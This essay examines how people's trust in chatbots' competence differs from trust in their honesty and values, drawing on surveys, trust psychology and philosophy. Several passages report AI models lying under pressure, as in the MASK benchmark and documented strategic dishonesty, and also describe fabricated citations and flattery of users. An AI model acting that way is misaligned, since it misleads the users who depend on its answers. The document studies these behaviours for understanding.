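# Performance trust and moral trust in AI systems, and how trust in chatbots differs between groups of people

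## What it means to trust a chatbot

A chatbot is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that is trained on text and produces the chatbot's answers. Researchers who study trust in chatbots draw on two older bodies of work, one on why people trust colleagues and managers, and the other on why pilots and plant operators trust automatic controls. They distinguish performance trust, the expectation that a system is reliable and competent at its task, from moral trust, the expectation that it is ethical, honest and well-meaning.

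Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. Doctors generally advise against the combination because it raises the risk of bleeding. We can ask whether the chatbot's answer is correct, which a pharmacist could quickly check. We can also ask whether the chatbot is honest with him, or whether it presents a guess as settled fact or steers him toward another painkiller because the chatbot's maker profits from the sale. What he does next doesn't depend only on whether he believes the answer. He might believe it and still call the pharmacy, or partly doubt it and take the ibuprofen anyway because it is late and his back hurts.

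Correctness is the easiest of these to measure. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini on four patient questions about each of 20 cancer drugs, checking the answers against a specialist centre's fact sheets. Mean accuracy was 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. Those figures are high, but patients can't tell from a mean whether the particular answer they received is accurate.

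KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults and found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, a report for the polling company Gallup, Raynes and Maese (2026) estimate that about 14 million US adults have skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider after using AI.

### Why trust needs something to lose

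The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions" of another. The trusting party is willing because they expect the other to do something that matters to them, and they must remain willing even if they cannot watch or control what the other does.

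Being vulnerable, in this sense, means having something important at stake. Without vulnerability, trust is hard to distinguish from predictability or cooperation. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, his employees can predict what he will do, but they won't trust him with bad news. An employee may also work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because she knows a powerful manager will punish him if he crosses her. The manager's protection means she puts very little at risk by cooperating.

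The definition also includes uncertainty, because if the man on warfarin could look up the interaction himself and be sure of it, he would not need to trust the chatbot. But risk and uncertainty are not enough for trust. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on uncertain rain, yet Mayer and colleagues deny that the farmer trusts the weather, because they reserve trust for parties that seem to act with a will of their own. Philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can be a proper object of trust at all.

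Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, extended the idea to machines. They define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automatic system. They distinguish this attitude from the beliefs that shape it, the intention it shapes, and the action that may or may not follow. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may not have time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than doing the job by hand.

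The two definitions differ on whether trust is a willingness or an attitude, but neither includes behaviour. Both fit a plainer definition, in which trust is willingness to depend on someone or something when the outcome is uncertain and could be harmful. Reliance is acting on a system's output or handing it a task, whether or not the person says they trust it. Mayer and colleagues point out that trusting carries no risk until a person acts on it.

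They also argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are being trusted to do. A person might trust a chatbot to draft a letter of complaint but not to say which pills are safe to take together.

### From what a system is like to what people do

Trustworthiness means the features of a system that make it deserve trust, whether or not people notice them. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement that the system has those features. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, describes a sequence in which actual trustworthiness influences perceived trustworthiness, which leads to trust, which leads to trusting behaviour, or reliance.

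Most of this sequence comes from a model by Mayer and colleagues, in which people judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. In the model, people also differ in their general propensity to trust, so two people can form the same opinion of someone and still trust that person to different degrees. They act on their trust only when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. With the same level of trust, the man on warfarin might take a chatbot's word about which film to watch but not about a drug. If he does act on its advice, a good outcome raises his opinion of the chatbot and a bad one lowers it.

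Everett and colleagues warn that the sequence is "far from a rule", and each step in it can fail.

It is especially hard for users to judge how trustworthy a chatbot actually is. Developers train the underlying model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. What it learns is stored in billions of numerical settings that users cannot inspect and even specialists can only partly interpret. Users therefore have to judge a chatbot by what it writes and what they have heard about the company behind it.

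Reputation can be a reasonable basis for trust. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. But reputation is second-hand evidence, and a chatbot's own output can mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise answers in real conversations, points to experimental evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer only weakly.

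*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can judge an adviser's accuracy from conversation alone. Participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an LLM adviser that the researchers had instructed to argue for a right or a wrong answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, and so couldn't see how accurate the adviser had been, they went along with a consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time.

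Honesty was even harder to judge. In another of the experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and those with the consistently wrong adviser noticed that it was often wrong. The adviser had been instructed to mislead them, but they could not tell deceit from ignorance. When asked why it was wrong, they gave nearly the same score to errors (5.7) as to instructions to mislead them (5.9).

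People can also accept that a system is good and still choose not to rely on it. In a poll of 1,397 US adults, Quinnipiac University asked people to assume that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. Wanting both may be sensible, since two readers can catch each other's mistakes. The 14% are harder to explain, because they chose the reader that the question described as less accurate. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research in which some users were similarly reluctant to accept AI predictions that were substantially more accurate than human ones, even when the system explained them.

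### When stated trust and behaviour part ways

The most extensive evidence is on whether trust leads to reliance, and it also gives the most reason to doubt that surveys can predict behaviour.

In the experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues gave some of their 123 students an adviser that was wrong four times running. In a survey at the end, these students rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Yet 61% of them had taken its answer on the fifth question, compared with the roughly 40% that the researchers would expect by chance. The 61% should be read with caution, because the student felt unsure about the fifth question, which gave the adviser its best chance to persuade, and the model (OpenAI's GPT-4.5, since retired) was instructed to be as persuasive as it could. Even so, the students' low opinion of the adviser protected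 them much less than one might expect.

A Quinnipiac University survey found that 51% of US adults had used AI to research topics they were curious about, while 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. The second figure measures performance trust. At least 30% of adults had therefore used AI for research without trusting it that much. This can be reasonable, because someone curious about how volcanoes form loses little if the answer is wrong. They are barely vulnerable, so they have little need for trust.

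In the KFF poll, 65% of the people who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool were concerned about the privacy of that information. Their concern is closer to a matter of moral trust, since it is about how a company will treat them rather than whether its product gets facts right.

Interviews about how students choose between AI and human experts, reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), suggest one reason why. The students were openly sceptical of AI, citing false statements, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but avoided them, because asking an expert meant risking embarrassment or looking incompetent. Comfort, rather than credibility, determined which source they used. Interviews cannot establish how common this is.

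How much people say they trust moral advice can also differ from how much it influences them. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. They also describe people who say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem too high.

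Avoiding chatbots does not prove that a person distrusts them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked US adults who never use chatbots for their reasons. Of these, 83% cited a lack of interest and 79% cited concern about what would happen to their personal information.

Stated trust can still be some guide to behaviour. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the system and their tendency to follow its advice, where 1 would be a perfect match. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. But the study also reports negative correlations within the groups that received different kinds of explanation or none, two of them at −0.35. Because the pooled and group correlations have opposite signs, how much a person says they trust the system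 is an unreliable predictor of what that person will do.

Surveys can give very different pictures of how much people say they trust AI. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% told KFF that they trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. West Health reports that in its separate survey with Gallup, only 33% of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, while 34% distrusted it. Both surveys measured performance trust in the same country, within months of each other. However, KFF counted anyone who had used AI this way in the past year, while the Gallup figures cover the past 30 days. The wording also differed. The question in West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* offered the answer "neither trust nor distrust", which a third of recent users chose. Some of the apparent gap between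 how much people say they trust AI and how they use it may therefore come from survey methods.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust leads people to rely on automation when they shouldn't. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust leads people to reject automation that would have helped, as when some paper mill operators refused to use automatic controllers.

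So more trust is better only when people trust too little to begin with. If a chatbot wrongly tells the man on warfarin that he can take ibuprofen, the more he trusts it, the more likely he is to bleed. If it correctly warns him not to, he is at risk when he distrusts the warning and takes ibuprofen anyway. Everett and colleagues conclude that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than for people to trust it.

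Trust can match a system's average reliability and still be misplaced. Lee and See also ask whether trust rises and falls with real differences in capability, which they call resolution, and whether it applies to particular functions of a system, which they call specificity. Someone who is 95% confident in every answer from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time has the right level of trust overall, but will still accept all of its wrong answers.

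*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, concludes that warnings change what people are aware of more readily than what they do, which is a problem for designers who hope to fix overreliance with warnings. The review singles out an online experiment in which 400 people worked on logic problems and numerical estimates with help from an LLM. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Making advice harder to use can shift how much people rely on it overall, but it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

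Feedback worked better. When Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Outside the laboratory, people seldom get that kind of correction, and when they do, it tends to come late or be hard to separate from the effects of other causes. If the man takes the ibuprofen and feels fine, he has learned only that the combination did him no obvious harm this once, but he will probably trust the chatbot a little more next time.

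## How trust in competence differs from trust in values

A good outcome gives the man on warfarin a little reason to trust the chatbot's competence (performance trust) but almost none to trust its values (moral trust), because a dishonest chatbot can also be right.

### The parts of each kind of trust

Performance trust and moral trust are both forms of what Mayer and colleagues call perceived trustworthiness, because people form these expectations before they decide whether to depend on a system. Everett and colleagues call them kinds of trust, which does little harm as long as nobody confuses them with reliance.

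The most detailed account of the parts of performance trust and moral trust comes from Malle and Ullman (2023), two psychologists who built a trust questionnaire called the MDMT. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* describes a study in which 92 people sorted 41 words and phrases related to trust into groups. Participants could make two to six groups, which they named afterwards. About three quarters made four or more, although fewer would have been less work. The most common names were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring".

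Those names match the five parts of trust in the current MDMT. Performance trust is trust that a system is competent (it has the skill the task requires) and reliable (it applies that skill consistently). Moral trust is trust that the system is ethical (it follows moral principles), transparent (it is honest about what it knows and does), and benevolent (it looks out for other people's good).

The word "transparent" can mislead here because in AI research it usually means that people can inspect how a system works. A company could publish all of a chatbot's code and still train it to deceive customers. In this questionnaire, "transparent" refers to honesty. The people in the sorting study named that group "honest", "authentic" or "candid", and the questionnaire's 2019 manual (Ullman and Malle, *MDMT*) called the same part "sincere".

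Everett and colleagues stress that moral trust depends on whether people treat the system as something that has morals. It doesn't require the system to really be honest or kind, or philosophers to settle whether a machine has intentions.

The parts can also vary separately, as they do in people. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor who is highly able and has a reputation for integrity but feels no particular attachment to the employee. The employee might not tell this mentor about a serious mistake, since the mentor might use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works is no safer, because they could damage the employee's career by mentioning the mistake to the wrong person.

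### Three schemes that nearly match

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See, writing about automatic controls, use performance (what a system does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers made it). The table shows both alongside the MDMT.

| Kind of trust | What a person judges | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Malle and Ullman |
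|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Can it do the task? | Ability | Performance | Competent |
| Performance | Does it do the task steadily? | Partly integrity | Performance | Reliable |
| Moral | Does it follow good principles? | Integrity | Process | Ethical |
| Moral | Is it honest? | Integrity | Process | Transparent |
| Moral | Does it mean well? | Benevolence | Purpose | Benevolent |

The rows are only approximate. For example, Mayer and colleagues count consistent past behaviour as a sign of integrity, whereas Ullman and Malle list "consistent" and "predictable" under reliability, which belongs to performance trust. Each choice suits its subject. A manager who applies a rule to one employee and waives it for another gives people reason to wonder what his principles are, whereas a chatbot that answers the same question differently on two occasions may do so only because it picks its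 words partly at random. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that even in people, consistency is not enough for integrity, because a person can be consistently selfish.

"Process" is harder to classify as trust in competence or trust in values. In a colleague, it corresponds to keeping to acceptable principles, but for machines Lee and See apply it to whether the algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. A mill operator who understands how a controller adjusts the steam has a reason to trust it, but he hasn't made a moral judgement about it.

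The loosest match is between purpose and benevolence. Lee and See connect the two because a machine embodies its designers' intentions, but they define purpose as the degree to which people are using the machine as its designers intended. Everett and colleagues point out that one questionnaire built on this scheme measures purpose with the statement "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task." A chatbot that fraudsters built to persuade pensioners to hand over their savings would score very well on this item, so a high score doesn't establish benevolence.

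"Benevolence" also means different things to different authors. Mayer and colleagues define it as wanting to do good to the particular person who is trusting, apart from any profit motive, which suggests some attachment to that person. Malle and Ullman's MDMT describes it with words such as "kind" and "shows goodwill", which don't require attachment to anyone in particular. A commercial chatbot that treats all its customers considerately could be benevolent by the MDMT's definition but not by Mayer and colleagues' stricter one.

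### What trust is about and how it arises

Psychologists also distinguish cognitive from affective trust. This differs from the distinction between performance and moral trust. The usual version comes from *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995), a study of 194 managers and professionals. Cognition-based trust rests on good reasons to believe that a colleague is reliable and dependable. Affect-based trust rests on emotional bonds and mutual care.

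Everett and colleagues describe cognitive trust in AI as a conclusion from evidence and affective trust as an emotional response. Both terms concern how trust arises, whereas performance trust and moral trust differ in what the trust is about. Someone who studies a company's privacy record and concludes that it will not sell her conversations has moral trust based on reasoning. Someone else may feel at ease with a chatbot's warm, fluent voice and assume that it knows medicine, which is performance trust based on a feeling. Lee and See make the same distinction, listing performance, process and purpose as the information that trust draws on, and separately describing how people take that information in, whether by analysis, by analogy with familiar cases, or by emotion.

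McAllister's definitions help explain why people confuse his distinction with the one between performance trust and moral trust. His cognition-based trust is mostly about dependability, which resembles performance trust, and his affect-based trust is mostly about care, which resembles moral trust. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, object that expecting a colleague to be kind is still a belief. They would keep "affect-based" for trust that comes from emotions and moods, and use "cognition-based" for trust that comes from beliefs, including beliefs about someone's motives. They also cite a meta-analysis of work teams in which measures of the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.76, high enough to raise doubts about whether the usual questionnaires separate feeling from thinking.

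Integrity is the clearest example of how the distinction between cognition-based and affect-based trust differs from the one between performance and moral trust. Legood and colleagues note that researchers have likened ability and integrity to cognition-based trust, and benevolence to affect-based trust. This groups integrity with competence, whereas it is a moral dimension in the MDMT.

How trust arose can still affect how long it lasts. McAllister argued that once people are confident that a colleague cares about them, they explain away evidence to the contrary. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who has grown fond of one might keep trusting its facts and its motives long after it gave reason to doubt them.

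### Hard cases

A chatbot can have the right answer and give a wrong one on purpose. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model a factual question neutrally several times and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also give it a task that creates a reason to misstate the same fact, such as writing a press statement. The model lies if its statement contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false. None of the leading models in their main results was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, even though the most capable tended to be accurate on over 70% of the neutral questions. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages can't be applied to current ones, but they show that a system can be both accurate and dishonest.

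Moral trust in such a chatbot should fall. Someone who only wants correct answers might reply that performance trust should fall too, since a lie is as useless to them as a mistake. Who is doing the deceiving is also debatable. In one of the benchmark's six kinds of scenario, as described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), hidden instructions give the model the facts and encourage it to tell users something else. A user who found this out might reasonably blame whoever wrote the instructions. The test also doesn't check whether the model means to mislead anyone, since Ren and colleagues build that intent into the scenarios.

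An honest bungler sincerely reports what it believes but is often wrong. By the definitions, performance trust in it should fall and moral trust should stay the same. That seems right for a chatbot that gets film trivia wrong, but less so for one that gives wrong drug doses. Patients would not excuse a doctor who sincerely believed a wrong dose was right but never checked it, because doctors have a duty to be competent. If a chatbot can't have duties, the duty falls on the company that offered it as a source of medical advice, and moral trust in the company should fall even if every answer was sincere.

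Chatbots sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and it is unclear whether they do so by mistake or to deceive. Everett and colleagues think sincerity matters more for chatbots than for earlier systems, partly because chatbots have a reputation for "lying" when they produce falsehoods. The method of Ren and colleagues suggests a way to check, which is to ask the model more than once, in neutral terms, whether the paper exists. If it consistently answers yes, the citation was an error and performance trust should fall. If it answers no but had presented the paper as real, the citation was a lie and moral trust should fall.

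But the model may say yes one time and no the next. Ren and colleagues then record that it has no belief and don't count the statement as a lie. That seems lenient, since a teacher would hardly excuse a student for making up references because he had no settled opinion on whether they existed. The student, though, knows that readers expect to be able to look up a reference, while a chatbot may only be producing text in the usual format of one. People may agree on every fact about how the invented citation came about and still disagree about how to judge it.

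Suppose a user asks a chatbot for ten short stories set in a hospital, and in every one the surgeon is a man and the nurse is a woman. If we treat this as poor modelling, the chatbot has copied a pattern from its training text and exaggerated it, since real hospitals have female surgeons and male nurses. Performance trust should then fall. If we treat it as unfairness, the ethical part of moral trust should fall. The two interpretations lead to different remedies, because matching the stories to employment statistics would correct the exaggeration, but most of the nurses would still be women, and a reader who objects to the stereotype would still object. Another reader may see nothing wrong with it. Mayer and colleagues define integrity as keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so these two readers can reach opposite verdicts on the stories even if both have understood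 them correctly.

Moral trust depends on both candor and benevolence, and flattery can bring the two into conflict. A chatbot that calls a hopeless business plan brilliant isn't being candid, so moral trust should fall, and so should performance trust if the user wanted an accurate assessment. Yet encouragement can be kind, and a nervous beginner may need it more than a list of faults. Whether the chatbot was benevolent depends on what happens to the user afterwards, and the praise wasn't kind if he puts his savings into the plan. Flattery may also raise people's trust when it should lower it. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which people saw flattering AI tools as both more intelligent and more moral.

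A refusal can lower performance trust, and it can raise or lower moral trust. If the chatbot only tells the man on warfarin to ask a pharmacist, he may conclude that it can't answer, and his performance trust will fall. If he thinks it could have answered, he may admire its caution or suspect that the company is protecting itself from lawsuits. The right conclusion depends on the reason for the refusal, which he usually can't see. Ren and colleagues define their honesty score as the share of cases without a lie, and they don't count refusals or evasions as lies, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Their test also leaves out deception by omission, so it could not detect a chatbot that recommended ibuprofen without mentioning the bleeding.

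### Why accuracy is weak evidence of honesty

Companies can measure accuracy easily and have good reason to advertise it. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of truthfulness as tests of honesty, although a model can do well on most of them by knowing more. They compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). This does not mean that computing power makes models lie, and Ren and colleagues think design choices and later training probably explain the differences in honesty. If so, developers have to work on honesty separately.

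Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, reports an apparently opposite result. Among small models, those that reasoned better scored worse on truthfulness, but above a certain size, typically around 3.5 billion parameters, the two improved together. Across 34 frontier models from ten labs, the correlation between reasoning and truthfulness was 0.72. Amin's title equates low truthfulness with lying, which Ren and colleagues reject. If the truthfulness scores mostly reflect whether answers are correct, Amin has shown that one kind of competence is correlated with another. That would support performance trust, but it wouldn't show what the same models would do if they had a reason to mislead.

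More recent experience also suggests that competence and good values don't always go together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the most advanced models now make fewer accidental false statements, but that researchers have documented incidents of strategic dishonesty, in which a system gives users false information to serve a broader goal. Someone who looked only at error rates would see the improvement and miss the dishonesty.

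The same gap limits what regulators and developers can achieve with better technology. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers but are strongly distrusted, largely because people see them as less moral. Making the weapons more accurate would not address that objection.

Evidence about one kind of trustworthiness can still have some bearing on the other. A company that is careful about facts may also be careful about honesty, and a chatbot that admits when it is unsure makes its competence easier to judge. But a pharmacist who checked 200 of a chatbot's answers about drug interactions and found 198 correct would have learned very little about whether it favours a sponsor. She would need to look at cases in which several painkillers were equally safe, so that recommending any of them would count as correct, and see whether the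 chatbot kept recommending the sponsor's brand.

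## Whether a chatbot can be trusted morally at all

If the pharmacist found that the chatbot kept recommending its sponsor's brand, she would have good reason to stop using it. She might also feel that it had betrayed her patients. Many philosophers would call that feeling a mistake, because they think a chatbot isn't the kind of thing that can betray anyone.

### The sceptical argument

Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

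1. We can rely on anything, simply by acting as though it will do what we need, but it makes sense to trust only someone who can have goodwill towards us or keep a commitment.
2. A chatbot can't have goodwill or keep a commitment.
3. So we can rely on a chatbot, but it makes no sense to trust it.

The first premise appears in Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which points out that people often go on relying on someone they have stopped trusting. In her example, somebody has poisoned the food in a shop. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, relying on new security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also expect him to want them to be safe. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another person's goodwill, and it leaves us open to betrayal. Kant's neighbours, by contrast, only relied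 on his regular habits to tell the time. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them.

Later philosophers kept Baier's contrast but disagreed about what trust adds to reliance. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) reviews the main answers. Jones (1996) thinks trust adds optimism about the other person's goodwill. Holton (1994) thinks it adds a stance that we take only towards people, which is why we can feel betrayed when they fail us. For Hawley (2014), trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will keep it. Her version doesn't require goodwill, so it suits everyday dealings better, since we can trust an accountant who has no feelings about us either way.

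Hawley also illustrates the contrast with an example that Donati (2024) quotes at length in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions*. If a friend promises to look after a precious vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner can be angry and demand an apology. If the vase breaks because a shelf collapsed, the owner may be upset, but it would be absurd to demand an apology from the shelf.

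Ryan (2020) applied these ideas to AI. He accepts that AI can meet a "rational" standard, which only requires us to predict that it will perform well, but he thinks this standard describes reliability rather than trust. He argues that AI can't meet the standards that would make it trustworthy, because it has no emotions towards the people who use it and isn't responsible for what it does. He would therefore replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces such objections to decades of philosophical work on trust between people.

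Most of performance trust is what the sceptics call reliance. They don't mind the man on warfarin expecting a chatbot to know about drug interactions, but they object if he expects it to be honest with him or to care whether he bleeds. Their argument is therefore almost entirely about moral trust.

### Trust that needs no goodwill

Sceptics have to explain why people so readily talk of trusting things that have no will. We trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, in one of Viehoff's examples, and wonder whether we can trust a phone battery to last through a run. A sceptic can call such talk a metaphor, or a mistake about what the thing can do. Some philosophers take it literally, and Viehoff compares three of their accounts.

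Nguyen (2022) holds that we trust something when we rely on it and have stopped questioning whether it will do what we rely on it to do. In this sense a climber can trust a rope, or even the ground. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) similarly require that we plan to rely on something without seeking more information about whether it can do the job. Nickel (2022) gives a more demanding account for medical AI, in which a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something that matters and expects it to do what it ought to do. If it fails, she blames the designers.

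Sceptics reply that these accounts draw the line between trust and reliance in the wrong place. By Nguyen's definition, Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped checking whether he was on time, but Baier used this case as an example of reliance without trust. The definition also seems to exclude people who check on someone they trust.

A bigger problem with defending moral trust this way is that the climber's trust in the rope is performance trust. Nguyen may well be right that trust doesn't require goodwill, which would make the first premise false, but people still couldn't expect goodwill from the rope. Nickel comes closer to moral trust because he includes what a system ought to do, but even he directs the blame at people.

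Much of the dispute is about betrayal. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) asks what it could mean to feel betrayed by your car. Viehoff answers that betrayal is too strong a test even between people. When a student he trusted to attend an online meeting doesn't turn up, he is only slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. He suggests that broken trust always involves surprise, a sudden reversal of what we expected, and machines can surprise us as well as people can. But the violinist won't ask the bow for an apology, and a sceptic could say that this is the difference Hawley had in mind.

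Viehoff finds no view clearly best and suggests asking which concept of trust would be most useful. The sceptics' practical worry is that people who learn to say "I trust the AI" in Nguyen's thin sense will also expect care and responsibility from it, which it makes sense to expect only from people. Viehoff thinks this may happen, but he also sees a drawback to banning the word. If it makes no sense to trust a chatbot, it makes no sense to distrust one either, and users can only decline to rely on it. He thinks people need distrust, with the anger and vigilance that come with it, when large companies build technology that is hard to understand and hard to avoid. Open distrust might also push designers to do better.

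Viehoff acknowledges that this depends on guesses about how people will use a word. A sceptic could also get most of the benefit by distrusting the companies.

### Whether trained honesty is enough

A defender of moral trust might instead dispute the second premise. Developers can train chatbots to be honest, and perhaps a stable disposition to tell the truth does everything a commitment does, whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

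Simion and Kelp (2023) defend a general version of this idea, which Donati summarises. They argue that an AI system has obligations that come from its function, which depends on what the designers intended or on what the system must do reliably to remain useful. The more strongly a system is disposed to meet these obligations, the more trustworthy it is, and it doesn't need feelings or character to be trustworthy. If part of a chatbot's function is to tell users the truth, a strong enough disposition to do so makes it trustworthy in that respect.

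Baier's definition already excludes this, because she contrasts goodwill with "dependable habits", and a trained disposition looks much like a dependable habit. Fossa, another sceptic whom Donati discusses, adds that people can betray us because they choose their own goals, whereas a machine's goals always come from its designers, so a machine that fails has only malfunctioned. Function is also a doubtful source of moral obligations. A chatbot built for fraud does what its designers intended, so anyone who derives obligations from designers' intentions has to explain why it isn't trustworthy.

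Dispositions still matter despite these replies. People owe much of their honesty to their upbringing, and we don't trust them less for it. The man on warfarin mainly wants to know whether the chatbot will mislead him, and that depends on its dispositions. But chatbots may not have the right ones. The leading models that Ren and colleagues tested often lied when pressured to, so their honesty was not a stable disposition. Newer models may do better.

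*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) defends the second premise without mentioning goodwill. Pritchard argues that we can trust a source of information in the way we trust people only if it at least believes what it tells us. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately and well because it is her job. A pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons might feel betrayed to learn that she didn't believe what she taught. Pritchard thinks a chatbot can't believe what it says, and is in this respect more like a thermometer than a liar, because it imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it produces.

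The most disputable step in Pritchard's argument is that a chatbot has no beliefs, and he notes that some researchers disagree. Part of his evidence is that AI systems can misdescribe an image after changes to its pixels that people can't see, but the study he cites dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. He also points out that chatbots readily withdraw invented claims when a user challenges them, whereas a liar would probably stick to the story. That is a fair point about invented facts, but it fits less well with the lies in which models contradicted the answers they had given to neutral questions. Pritchard could call this more imitation, but it still makes a chatbot unlike a thermometer, whose reading doesn't change to match what someone would prefer.

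Donati places AI systems between people and objects. She thinks that both the sceptics and Simion and Kelp overlook the moral side of depending on these systems. Her main example is a driverless car that must choose whom to hit, which she contrasts with a broken thermostat. The example shows that a lot can depend on what a machine does, but the same is true of a bridge, and nobody thinks that bridges have values. Donati's better point is that the car assesses the situation and selects among outcomes that matter morally, so passengers have to expect something of its choices as well as its brakes. It remains open whether that expectation is about the car or the engineers who programmed it.

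### Trusting the company instead

Some people would say that moral trust belongs with the engineers and their employers. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier warns that we will mistake AI services for friends, and that the corporations behind them will take advantage of the confusion. He wants governments to regulate the organisations that control and use AI, not the AI itself.

This appeals to sceptics because a company can make promises and a court can hold it to them. Baier's shopkeeper example helps to show what moral trust in a company would involve. The man on warfarin can rely on a chatbot's maker to prevent dangerous drug advice because a death would be bad for business. To trust the company morally, he would have to expect it to protect him even if nobody could trace the harm back to it.

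But trust in the company can't fully replace trust in the chatbot, even though a developer's honesty is some evidence about the chatbot's. Nobody at the company reads most answers before users do, and well-meaning developers can still release a chatbot that misleads people. Often more than one company is involved, as when one trains a model and another builds it into a product with its own hidden instructions.

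Critics also worry that calling AI trustworthy lets companies avoid responsibility. Everett and colleagues discuss this concern as "agency laundering", in which attention shifts from the responsibilities of developers to those of the machine. The experiments they cite support only part of this concern. In simulated flight tasks, people made more errors with AI recommendations than without them, and in a simulated drone strike, people with AI assistance felt less responsible for their decisions. Both studies concern the responsibility of users, and neither tests whether the public blames developers less when someone calls a system trustworthy.

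People might have less trust if they placed it in AI's makers instead of in AI. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people surveyed in Europe and the United States were wary of AI and trusted its makers even less. The comparison is of trust in general, so we can't tell from it whether people doubt the makers' honesty or their competence.

If moral trust in a chatbot were really trust in the company, and people used "AI" as shorthand for the companies, AI and its makers should get about the same ratings. The lower ratings for makers suggest that many people judge them separately, although differences in question wording could also produce a gap.

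### Moral trust as something people feel

Psychologists can study moral trust in AI without settling whether such trust makes sense. Everett and colleagues accept that trust in AI may be, strictly speaking, a conceptual mistake, but they think the evidence shows that people still treat AI as a social agent they can trust. People apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. In virtual reality, they even adjust their moral judgements to agree with AI characters, as they do with a group of humans.

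The most direct evidence is a 2026 preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett, two of whom also worked on the review that cites it. Participants said that "I trust the AI" makes sense and sounds natural, unlike "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". These comparisons are easy because neither the moon nor a number performs tasks for anyone. "I trust my car" would be a harder comparison because it also sounds natural, yet few people who say it mean that the car has good intentions.

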